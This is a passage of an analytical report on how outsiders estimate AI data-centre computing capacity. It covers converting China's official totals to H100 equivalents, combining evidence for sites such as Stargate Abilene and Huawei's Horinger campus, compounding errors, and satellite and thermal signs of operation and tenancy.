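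Two choices can each double a chip's stated number of operations per second. The first is whether to include the speedup from sparsity, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a set pattern. Nvidia normally advertises the speed with sparsity, but to Epoch AI's knowledge, most training of leading models doesn't use it. The second is which size of number to quote the speed for, since an H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

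| How the speed is stated | One H100, operations per second |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit without | 1.98 × 10^15 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 |

The same chip therefore has three accurate speeds, and the highest is four times the lowest. Anyone can look up a single chip's speeds on its data sheet, but it may be unclear which speed officials used to calculate a whole country's total.

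### China's official total

On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of March. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's report of the statement, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), doesn't give the numerical precision of those operations, so the total alone could mean anything from about 480,000 to 1.9 million H100 equivalents.

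The March figure is almost certainly 16-bit, judging by other official figures. In June, the National Data Administration gave a total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 and labelled it FP16, meaning 16-bit, according to Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). In July, officials gave an FP16 figure of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua (2026). The ministry's figure for June 2025 was 788 exaflops, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). A 177% rise from 788 gives 2,183, which nearly matches 2,185, so the ministry seems to have kept to one definition.

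- 1,882 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) = 1.9 million H100e

ChinaTalk's independent estimate for chips inside China at the end of 2025 is about 1.8 million H100e. The official figure for the same date converts to 1.6 million H100e, about 11% lower. The estimate closely matches the official figure for three months later.

An 11% difference is small given how uncertain the independent estimate is, and it may only reflect differences in what the two figures count. ChinaTalk counts chips that have reached China, including any still in warehouses. It also includes about 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips, and it is unclear whether the official total covers those. Without them, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to about 1.4 million H100e, so the official figure lies between its estimates with and without smuggled chips.

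The conversion could still be wrong in several ways. "FP16" doesn't indicate whether officials assumed sparsity, and if they did, the 1.6 million figure falls to 800,000. The conversion also assumes that every chip doubles its speed at 8 bits, as an H100 does, so it overstates the H100e for chips that don't. "Intelligent computing" may also include older or weaker processors that ChinaTalk left out.

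The official bodies don't quite agree with one another either. In August the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 exaflops for the end of June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 10% more than the other official figure for the same date, a difference of about 200,000 H100e. The statistics aren't precise enough to justify the four significant figures in "1,882".

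The growth rate is harder to accept than the level. The ministry's figure for June 2025 and the Data Administration's for December imply that China's capacity doubled in six months. The world total grew by about two-thirds over the same period, although buyers elsewhere faced far fewer restrictions on chips. Differences in how the two bodies count capacity could explain part of the jump, and officials may also have started counting previously missed sites.

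The rough size of the Chinese total, between one and two million H100e at the end of 2025, is reasonably well corroborated, because ChinaTalk built its estimate from sales, production and smuggling data rather than from the official total. The exact figure is still only an official claim. The Data Administration's count of 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips each would be easier to test, since clusters that size should be large enough to find.

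### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Companies that want investors, customers or staff gain from looking large, and announcing a huge site early may discourage rivals from building nearby. Khazna also made its announcements while the UAE was seeking American chips, and evidence of rapid construction could have helped that effort.

Governments have similar reasons, and in China some of the pressure may be local. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that some AI computing centres are used much more heavily than others, and said that those led by local governments and state-owned investment companies in particular needed to deliver more value. Officials who get credit for building capacity have little reason to point out that it is idle. Their capacity figures could be accurate and still give the wrong impression of how much computing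 the country does.

Understatement attracts less attention than overstatement, but it matters more for export controls and treaties. An operator may want to hide its costs from competitors, its turbines from regulators or its water use from neighbours. A company with smuggled chips has a reason to leave them out of its figures, but a government can include them in a national total without admitting that any particular company has them.

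Companies omit some figures for commercial reasons. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of its first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, but the published version left the figure out. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips, since Epoch AI puts servers and networking alone at about $26 million per megawatt. Publishing it would still have revealed a good deal about SpaceX's margins to competitors and customers.

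A company can have both motives at once. SpaceX has told investors about gigawatts of computing while arguing to regulators and a court that the turbines powering it were exempt from permits. An analyst who knows the audience for a figure can guess which way it might be biased, and should give more weight to a figure that goes against the speaker's interest.

### When the operator's figure is the best evidence

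Amazon's disclosure of its Trainium2 shipments is a good example of a figure that went against the company's interest. It was far below Epoch AI's estimate, and Amazon, which was trying to show that its chips were a success, could have let outsiders go on believing the higher number. Epoch was right to accept Amazon's figure, even though its own estimate was independent.

The operator is often the only source with direct knowledge of the number and type of chips in a building. Better chip figures also improve other estimates. Epoch AI considers a power estimate more trustworthy when it is calculated from a known number of chips than when it is calculated from cooling equipment. An analyst who dismissed every company statement as self-interested would have to rely on the cooling model, which has much larger errors.

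The most useful self-reports describe the past, give a date and define the unit. SpaceX's power figure does all three, and the company has published it for two consecutive quarters, each time with the figure for a year earlier. An inflated figure would be hard to keep up, because SpaceX would have to add to it every quarter while its spending on chips and its income from renting them out went through accounts that auditors do examine.

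## How are the sources combined into an estimate for one site?

A company's chip count, a permit and a satellite image each describe a different part of a site, so an analyst has to combine them to estimate the site's computing capacity. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, the developer, the owner of the chips, an electrical contractor and a state regulator have all published relevant figures. For Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, outsiders have little more than satellite images and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capacity at 1.019 million H100e and Horinger's at 81,000, but the Horinger figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

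### From chips to power and back

Epoch AI uses one of two formulas, depending on what it knows about a site. If it knows the number of chips, it calculates the power:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the memory, networking and ordinary processors in its server. The IT overhead covers IT equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip. Epoch's figures for Abilene imply 50,400 chips in each building, or 700 racks of 72. At about 1.8 kilowatts of server power per chip, the formula gives the 103 MW in the directory:

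- 50,400 chips × 1.8 kilowatts × 1.14 = 103 MW

If Epoch knows only the power, it works backwards:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the power drawn by the chip alone, which manufacturers usually publish. The server overhead accounts for the power used by everything else in the server. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, and Epoch uses the same value for servers from other makers.

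Either way, the last step is to convert the chips to H100e by their peak speed. For one building at Abilene:

- 50,400 × (5 × 10^15) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = 127,000 H100e

Epoch trusts a known chip count more than cooling equipment as a starting point because data sheets give a chip's power and speed fairly exactly. A chip count also lets an analyst calculate H100e without using power. If an analyst had identified the chips correctly but knew the building's IT power only as 103 MW, give or take a factor of 1.4, the answer could be anywhere from 91,000 to 178,000 H100e.

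Chip counts nearly always come from the company, so it makes sense to base the estimate on the chip count and check it against the site's cooling.

### Seven figures for Abilene's power

Epoch AI estimated Abilene's facility power at 147 MW per building, based on six figures that range from 139 to 190 MW. It doesn't list the six figures, but they probably overlap with the seven or more pieces of public evidence about facility power there.

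Three of the seven pieces of evidence come from the site's developer, Crusoe. Its *Impact Report 2024* gives 1.2 GW for a campus of eight buildings, 206 MW coming online in 2025, and up to 50,000 GB200s per building. The fourth comes from Oracle, which owns the chips and gave a figure of 618 MW for six buildings. The fifth is *Abilene Data Center Development*, the contractor Mortenson's account of its own work, which describes two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW. The sixth is a January 2025 application to build a 360.5 MW backup gas plant, mentioned in Lockwood's notes on the site. The seventh is the row of chillers in Epoch's satellite images.

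| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus total | 1.2 GW ÷ 8 | 150 MW | Crusoe |
| First two buildings | 206 MW ÷ 2 × 1.4 | 144 MW | Crusoe |
| Chips per building | 50,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 144 MW | Crusoe, with an assumed power per chip |
| Buildings delivered | 618 MW ÷ 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW | Oracle |
| Substations | 1.2 GW ÷ 8 | 150 MW | Mortenson |
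| Gas plant | 360.5 MW ÷ 2 | 180 MW | Permit application |
| Chillers | Cooling model | Between 139 and 190 MW | Epoch AI |

Three of the rows use 1.4, Epoch's default peak PUE. Crusoe says it designs for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, which would reduce 144 MW to 124–134 MW, but the peak PUE should be higher than the average.

The figures agree well, but several of them have the same origin. Crusoe (2025) announced the 1.2 GW, the eight buildings and the 50,000 GB200s that March. All three figures appear again in the impact report, and Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked for Crusoe on the deal, repeats the chip figure on its website. These three publications therefore count as only one source for the number of chips. Oracle's 618 MW may also come from Crusoe's design.

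The error of the average depends on whether the estimates are independent. If six estimates each had an independent error of a factor of 1.4, their average would have an error of a factor of about 1.15, which is exp(ln 1.4 ÷ √6). If all six repeated the same statement, the error would still be a factor of 1.4.

Mortenson is a separate company, and its substations are large enough to see from space, but it was working for Lancium, the developer of the wider campus. It began the 200 MW substation in May 2022, two years before Crusoe broke ground, so nobody can have sized that substation for these buildings. The match with 1.2 GW may be partly luck, or Crusoe may have planned as much as the site's connections could supply. The larger substation was fully energised by 10 March 2026, when only two buildings were running by Epoch AI's count, so it is evidence of what the campus could eventually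 draw.

The gas plant is the weakest of the seven. A notice from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which lists the site as the Longhorn Data Center, confirms five turbines of 34.1 MW each, or 170.5 MW of the plant's total. But the estimate of 180 MW per building assumes that the plant backs up all of the first two buildings and nothing else. If eight buildings shared it, the estimate would be 45 MW per building. According to The Texas Tribune, the site also has 62 diesel generators, which the calculation leaves out.

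*Stargate Abilene*, from another tracker, Cleanview, notes that Crusoe has ordered 29 GE turbines without saying where they will go. Together with Abilene's other turbines, they would provide about 1,180 MW. Cleanview suggests that most or all of them could be for Abilene, because the total is so close to the planned 1.2 GW. That is a reasonable guess, but the turbines can't then count as evidence for the 1.2 GW, since that figure was used to link them to the site.

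The chillers are the best check on Crusoe, since Epoch counts them in images that no company involved controls. They may not be a fully independent check, because Epoch tuned its cooling model on sites where it had other power figures, possibly including Abilene. The companies' statements, the substations, the gas plant and the chillers provide perhaps four separate sources of evidence, which is enough to count the facility power as corroborated.

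Comparing figures can also clarify what a number measures. Crusoe calls its 206 MW "data center capacity" without specifying IT or facility power. If it were facility power, eight buildings would need only 824 MW, far below the announced 1.2 GW, and each would have 74 MW for computers, too little for 50,000 GB200s. Treating the 206 MW as IT power resolves both discrepancies.

### Checking Abilene's chips

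In July 2024 Crusoe said that each building would be able to run up to 100,000 GPUs. In March 2025 it said 50,000 GB200s. A GB200 is strictly a pair of GPUs, so this could be the same number, or half as many if Crusoe was using the name for a single GPU. At 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 GPUs would need 200 MW of IT power, which is more than any of the seven figures allows for a whole building, so Crusoe must have meant 50,000 single GPUs.

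That is only what the buildings can hold. The evidence for what they do hold is Oracle's reports of deliveries. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reports that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200s by December 2025. Epoch counts 100,800 in the first two buildings.

Oracle's later statements allow a better test. Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call*, published in June 2026, reports that the company had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity. By 10 September the share was 75%. In a passage about Abilene, Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle as saying it delivered 131,000 GPUs there during the quarter between those two reports.

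- 131,000 GPUs ÷ (75% − 42%) = about 397,000 GPUs for the whole campus
- 397,000 ÷ 8 buildings = about 50,000 per building

The dates don't match exactly, and rounding in the percentages could change the answer by about 3%. Oracle's figures are still good support for the estimate, because Oracle was reporting shipments and had no need to make them match Crusoe's design. The chip count remains an assertion, but it is about as well supported as one can be without someone inspecting the site from inside.

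Epoch AI infers that the third and fourth buildings hold B300s, a newer chip than the B200s in the first two, partly because their chillers are slightly larger. This doesn't change the H100e estimate, since both chips count as about 2.5. But a B300 can draw 1.4 kW, so with an overhead factor of 1.74, 50,400 of them would need 123 MW, while Epoch gives every building 103 MW. If 103 MW were a hard limit, only about 42,000 B300s would fit in each building. Oracle's deliveries suggest 50,000, so either the overhead is lower for B300s or the later buildings can draw more than 103 MW.

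Errors about timing have been larger than any of these. One version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), dated 17 April, lists four buildings and 0.6 GW in operation. Another version, credited to Stewart and Cottier (2026), lists 0.3 GW. The lower figure fits Oracle's post of 22 April, which reported 200 MW in operation. The directory later dated the third and fourth buildings to 23 May, which also looks slightly early. Four buildings are 50% of the campus, and Oracle had delivered only 42% in June.

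Epoch added the last two buildings on 1 November, assuming that the eighth would take seven months from March because the third had taken seven months from a similar stage. That figure assumes the third building opened in April. Epoch now dates that opening to May, which would move the eighth building's opening to late November. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the campus's 1.019 million H100e depends on this extrapolation.

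### Horinger, step by step

There is no developer's report of chips per building for Huawei's campus, and no contractor's account of its substations. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain how Epoch AI made its estimate without these sources in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, adds the power of each building and one step in the estimate that the article leaves out.

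| Step | Evidence or arithmetic | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the North zone | Few or no cooling towers on its roofs | Four buildings left | Inferred |
| Estimate IT power | Cooling model | 286 MW | Inferred |
| Allow for empty racks | 286 MW × about 76% | 216 MW | Inferred, from an asserted occupancy rate |
| Exclude the building not yet running | 216 MW − 46 MW | 170 MW | Inferred |
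| Identify the chips | Huawei's sales about four months before each opening | Mostly Ascend 910C | Inferred |
| Count the chips | 170 MW ÷ about 1.5 kW per chip | 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | Inferred |
| Convert to H100e | 105,000 × 0.76, plus a little for the 910Bs | 81,000 H100e | Inferred, from an asserted chip speed |

The first step, which uses visible cooling equipment to rule out buildings, is one of the more convincing. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, so size alone can't distinguish them. In an August image, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling at all. Nothing had changed there for at least six months. AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so buildings with this little cooling can hardly be full of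 them.

It is less certain that the other four buildings contain only AI chips. Huawei's documents mention "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a variety of users. Any racks of ordinary servers would make the estimate too high.

The article leaves out one step, the allowance for empty racks. Some allowance is sensible because cooling shows only how much equipment a building could hold. The 76% is a reported occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If they were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e.

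Epoch counts three buildings as running, at 42, 45 and 83 MW. The 83 MW building accounts for about half of the site's power and computing, and it opened most recently, in August by Epoch's estimate. If it was only beginning to fill up, the site's actual computing capacity could be closer to 41,000 H100e than to 81,000.

The chip types come from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs, and Epoch assumes four months between sale and use. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger would have taken 11% of all the 910Cs available by August, which they find plausible. That share is plausible, but the check would reveal only a large error. It also relies on the same sales estimates used to determine the chip types, and outside estimates of Huawei's production differ widely.

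The figure of 0.76 H100e per chip is based on Huawei's disclosures. Specifications in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* give nearly the same ratio for 16-bit calculations. A system of 384 chips performs 300 × 10^15 operations per second, or 0.78 × 10^15 per chip, which is 79% of an H100. These are peak speeds. Epoch allows H100e to be calculated from 8-bit operations on whole numbers as well as from the floating-point operations that most training uses. H100e would therefore overstate the training performance of a chip that was better at whole-number operations.

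The estimate for Horinger depends more on the chip type than on the exact power. Epoch's figures imply 2.1 kilowatts per H100e there and 0.8 at Abilene. An analyst who assumed Horinger used Nvidia's latest chips would estimate 210,000 H100e from the same 170 MW, well above the top of Epoch's interval.

For a sixth building at Horinger, due in 2028, Epoch starts from a report that it can hold 100,000 accelerator cards, rather than from power. It multiplies that number by 76% for occupancy, which adds about 37,000 H100e. The cards aren't on site yet, so the figure describes a plan, but a similar report about the buildings already running would be more useful than another satellite image.

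Despite its weaknesses, the estimate supports a fairly firm conclusion that Huawei's Horinger site is much smaller than Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, even if Epoch badly underestimated Horinger's capacity. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If their figure for Colossus 2 is taken as given, the interval for Horinger is about 3% to 12%.

### How the errors compound

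When the chip count is unknown, computing capacity is IT power multiplied by computing per watt, and both may be wrong. Epoch's margin for IT power is a factor of 1.4. Suppose, purely for illustration, that computing per watt has a margin of 1.5. The worst case is 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1, but if the errors are independent they will rarely both be large and in the same direction. The combined factor is then:

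- exp(√(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.5)) = exp(√(0.113 + 0.164)) = about 1.7

An estimate of 100,000 H100e would have a range of about 59,000 to 170,000. The calculation has to use logarithms because these errors multiply. An estimate 40% above the true value and one about 29% below it are equally large errors, because both are off by a factor of 1.4.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual error. Adding a third independent error of a factor of 1.3, perhaps for the share of racks that are full, raises the combined factor only from 1.7 to 1.8. Learning exactly which chips a site uses would instead lower it from 1.7 to 1.4, and learning its exact power would lower it to 1.5.

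If the errors are correlated, the formula needs another term:

- exp(√(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.5 + 2ρ × ln 1.4 × ln 1.5))

Here ρ is the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0.5 the combined factor is 1.9, and at 1 it reaches the worst case of 2.1. This could happen if an analyst took both figures from a press release describing the finished site, with all its power and the newest chips, while half the site was still under construction.

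Errors can also cancel. If a company has disclosed its chip count and the analyst overestimates how much power each server draws, the power estimate will be too high and the computing per watt too low by the same factor, so the H100e estimate will still be correct.

Epoch's margin of 1.4 covers about 80% of cases. If the illustrative margin of 1.5 does too, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range runs from about half the estimate to about twice it. The top is then about four times the bottom, a ratio similar to that of Epoch's range for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000. The similarity is partly luck, because Epoch's calculation has more inputs, but it suggests that the range is about as wide as it should be.

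None of these formulas accounts for circular reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres. If Epoch then used that estimate to work out which chips were in those data centres, the two results would agree even if both were wrong. Epoch acknowledges this problem and uses only the ownership data that doesn't come from its data centre analysis.

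### Why trackers rank the same sites differently

At the start of 2026, two research groups seemed to disagree about the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that Epoch AI expected it to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch and SemiAnalysis counting different things. Epoch ranks single campuses. SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that a company has linked by fast networks so it can train one model across them. Its top two were Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, and its figures for both include ordinary cloud computing. Google's Columbus sites totalled more than 1 GW, but only about 500 MW was for AI. The Omaha cluster extends across the state line to Council Bluffs, Iowa, so it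 is much larger than the three buildings in Omaha that Epoch puts at 237 MW.

The two groups were also answering different questions. SemiAnalysis was ranking sites by size, while Epoch AI was forecasting when each would pass a threshold. The newsletter describes that threshold as a gigawatt of IT power, but Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast was for a gigawatt of facility power, which is only about 830 MW of IT power at Amazon's default peak PUE of 1.2. The two measures could also be confused for Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, which the developer describes as 1.4 GW of IT power and Epoch AI lists as 2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* points out that the largest site by power may not be the largest by computing capacity.

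It is harder to tell which group has better data. SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 facilities using satellite images, property records, permits and freedom-of-information requests, but it sells the full results, while Epoch publishes its calculations. Both rely on many of the same kinds of records, so if they agree on a figure, it may be because they read the same permit.

Epoch expected New Carlisle to pass a gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. By May, it listed New Carlisle as the largest site it tracked, at 1.1 GW, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*. The 1.1 GW figure is consistent with the forecast, but it is Epoch's own estimate, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings.

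SpaceX's filings suggest that Colossus 2 had passed a gigawatt by the end of June, but they don't show when. Abilene was late, with a facility power of about 580 MW across its four working buildings at the end of July. According to Epoch's current dates, it did not pass a gigawatt until November.

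## Can outsiders tell whether the chips are running and who uses them?

The estimate of 1.019 million H100e for Abilene describes what the site's equipment could do at full load. Outsiders can often tell whether a building is switched on, at least to within a few months. They have much more difficulty finding out how heavily its chips are being used, and they mostly have to rely on the companies involved to learn who is using them.

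### Vapour, fans and parked cars

At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Cottier and Bye first checked that the buildings looked finished, with cooling units, generators and car parks in place and no construction under way. They then looked for signs of activity. One satellite image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured "ghosts" around several cooling fans.

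The ghosts appear because a satellite records different colours of light a fraction of a second apart. A turning fan blade moves between these recordings, so it leaves coloured smears, while a still object lines up in every colour and looks normal. The vapour appears when warm, damp air from a cooling tower meets air cold enough to condense its moisture.

Epoch AI used these signs to date the opening of each building.

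| Building | Image | What it shows | Epoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 June 2025 | Finished exterior, fan ghosts | Running |
| 4 | 5 March 2026 | Cooling towers but no vapour, a crane overhead | Not yet at full capacity |
| 4 | 12 May 2026 | Fan ghosts, cars parked in front | Running |
| 5 | 18 August 2026 | Finished exterior, fan ghosts | Running |
| 2 | 18 August 2026 | Little construction left, no sign of operation | Due to open around 22 December |

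The missing vapour at Building 4 in March is useful evidence because Building 1 had vapour above its towers on the same day, which shows the weather was cold enough for a plume to be visible. A missing plume on a hot July day would be very weak evidence.

An opening date based on images is usually the date of the first image that shows a building running. Building 4 could have started at any time in the ten weeks between the March and May images. The date for Building 2 is a forecast. A local government announcement implied that the building was complete around 23 September, and Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers.

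Parked cars are a weaker sign, since construction workers park there too, but they seem to have helped at Abilene. In March 2026 Epoch AI noticed fewer cars beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, and suggested that the newer two might still be starting up. The operating power Oracle reported in a post a month later was only enough for two buildings, which fits that explanation.

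None of these signs shows that a building is full of working chips. Operators test cooling equipment before they install all the servers, and a fan may turn when only one hall is in use.

### Thermal images from satellites and drones

Thermal cameras record the heat that equipment gives off, so they can show activity that an ordinary photograph misses. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were warm. At that resolution, one of the 5.5-metre fans at Google's Omaha site would span about 1.6 pixels. An analyst could pick out a warm row of cooling units but probably not count the fans that were turning.

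SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal satellite images can reveal when a site starts up, often days or weeks before a public announcement. The article gives neither an error rate nor the smallest load the satellite could detect. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to accept because thick cloud blocks infrared light, and SatVu's product specification lists a cloud assessment for every image.

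Estimating megawatts from warmth is harder still. SatVu's sensor records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of up to 5 micrometres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says that measuring the actual temperature of the sea surface requires two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for moisture in the air. Satellites that record both have much coarser resolution. A chiller is a different target from the sea, but moisture interferes with measurements of both. SatVu's images are therefore probably better for comparing two chillers in the same picture than for measuring how hot either one is.

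Outsiders could not work out the load even from an exact temperature. A cooling tower removes most of its heat by evaporating water, so it can get rid of many megawatts without becoming very hot.

Drones fly much closer. On 9 March 2026, the monitoring company SynMax flew one over the cloud company Nebius's data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. According to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), the first 50 MW building had a reported start date of October 2025, but its rooftop cooling units were installed and all cold. The second building had a reported start date of February 2026, but workers were still putting up its steel frame and walls.

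This is good evidence that the first building was not running anywhere near 50 MW, because that much heat would have had to leave through the cooling equipment. It doesn't rule out a few racks being tested, since SynMax doesn't report temperatures or the smallest load it could detect. A cold roof also doesn't explain the delay. The building might have been waiting for chips, power or a customer.

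SatVu and SynMax both sell thermal monitoring, so they have good reason to publicise their successes. Epoch AI doesn't sell it and sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when sites begin operating, which suggests that the images are useful. But nobody seems to have published an independent test of how closely the heat in such images tracks a data centre's electrical load. A convincing test would compare a year of the utility's meter readings for one site with estimates that analysts had made from thermal images before seeing the readings.

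### What a power reading leaves out

Suppose that an outsider did get the meter readings, and that a site with 100 MW of IT power was drawing 60 MW for its IT equipment. That could mean several things:

- Every server is busy but running at 60% of its peak power.
- 60% of the servers are running flat out, and the rest are off.
- Half of the servers are running flat out, and the other half are idle but still draw a fifth of their peak power (50 MW + 10 MW).

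The reading rules out a site working at full load, so it puts an upper limit on total activity, but it doesn't show what that activity is.

The site in SatVu's picture of Rockdale is a bitcoin mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a press account of the image, identifies it in the headline, but outsiders could not have identified it from the heat, because a megawatt spent on mining bitcoin warms the air as much as a megawatt spent on AI. Training a model and answering users' questions also produce the same heat per megawatt, and both can run on the same chips.

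Outsiders can learn a little more from how a site's power demand changes over time. A large training run can swing it in under a second, while the power used to serve users is likely to rise and fall over the day. A utility with very detailed readings might be able to tell the two apart at a site that did only one of them. But batteries can smooth out the swings, and many sites probably do both. Occasional satellite pictures can't show the pattern. Monitoring workloads from inside the building would be far more direct, but it needs the operator's cooperation.

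### How much capacity stands idle

Estimates of idle capacity are hard to compare because they measure different things. Epoch's figure of 60–80% for typical power consumption describes sites already in operation, so it leaves out chips in warehouses and in buildings that haven't opened.

Grundfos' *Report on fluid systems enabling water energy coordination for computing infrastructure* puts the overall utilisation of China's national computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026. Grundfos is a pump manufacturer and presumably took the figure from another source. China's official total for the same date converts to about 2.2 million H100e. If 71.4% were the share of chips in use, about 1.6 million H100e would be in use and 600,000 idle.

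However, the 71.4% may be the share of racks that are occupied, rather than the share that are active. It is close to the 76% occupancy rate that Epoch used for the Horinger district. If it is also an occupancy rate, the idle share could be much larger, because an occupied rack can be idle. Either way, a national average doesn't show how much work a particular site is doing.

There seems to be no public count of chips waiting for power in the United States. The gap between chips sold and chips in known data centres doesn't measure this, because it also includes chips in transit, awaiting installation or at sites nobody has found. The Vineland survey found that the building was cold, but didn't show whether it contained any chips.

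Rental prices give indirect evidence of whether chips are in use. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 in late November. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute compiles the price index, said that Asian cloud companies with Chinese customers had spare capacity after new American restrictions and were trying to sell it to US buyers. He also said that prices had begun falling in October, before the restrictions came out, so the restrictions can't be the only cause. The price was still almost 60% higher than a year earlier, which makes it unlikely that large numbers of B300s were idle for lack of customers.

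### Owners, landlords and tenants

The owner of a data centre's building, the owner of its chips and the user of those chips can all be different companies. At Abilene, Crusoe and its partners own the building, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Satellite images and permits mostly concern the building, and sales records mostly concern the chips, while the user may be named only in a private contract.

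Users are especially hard to identify in cloud companies' data centres, because these companies can divide a building among many customers and change the division at any time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, but that neither should be assumed to rent everything these clouds have. Even if Epoch knew everything else about a site, it might not know what share each tenant used.

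A contract can also end without any visible change at the site. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If the chips had already been running, another customer could have taken them over with no change in satellite images. A contract does not prove that the customer is using the chips, either. Chinese companies were asking data centre operators about reserving capacity that month because they feared new restrictions, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

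Epoch AI deals with this uncertainty by labelling the owner and the user of each site separately as "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

| Site | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (confident) | OpenAI (confident) |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Alibaba (confident) | Alibaba (likely) |
| Google Omaha | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) |

The labels for Zhangbei, a site in northern China, come from Globaia's *datacenter buildout*, which reproduces Epoch's data. The lower confidence about who uses the chips makes sense, because Alibaba runs a cloud business and could be renting some of them out.

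Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71. Its records of particular batches of chips have more gaps, with a user listed for only 161 of 248. Epoch's confidence labels are helpful, but it doesn't attach probabilities to them in its guide to the data, so readers can't check whether, say, nine out of ten "confident" labels are right.

### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Who uses the chips matters most when a company rents chips it isn't allowed to buy. Chinese companies can't legally import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but until November 2026 American rules generally let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud company.

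According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a company that investors set up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani says its customers don't own the chips, so a list of chip owners could be accurate without mentioning ByteDance.

The contract can also omit the tenant's own name. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes a Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian entity instead, which the companies thought might attract less scrutiny. Four engineers flew in from Beijing with the training data on hard drives in their suitcases,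 so monitoring the site's internet traffic would not have revealed the delivery.

Estimates of the total are correspondingly wide. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper limit comes from subtraction:

1. Start with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025.
2. Subtract chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which leaves about 16 million.
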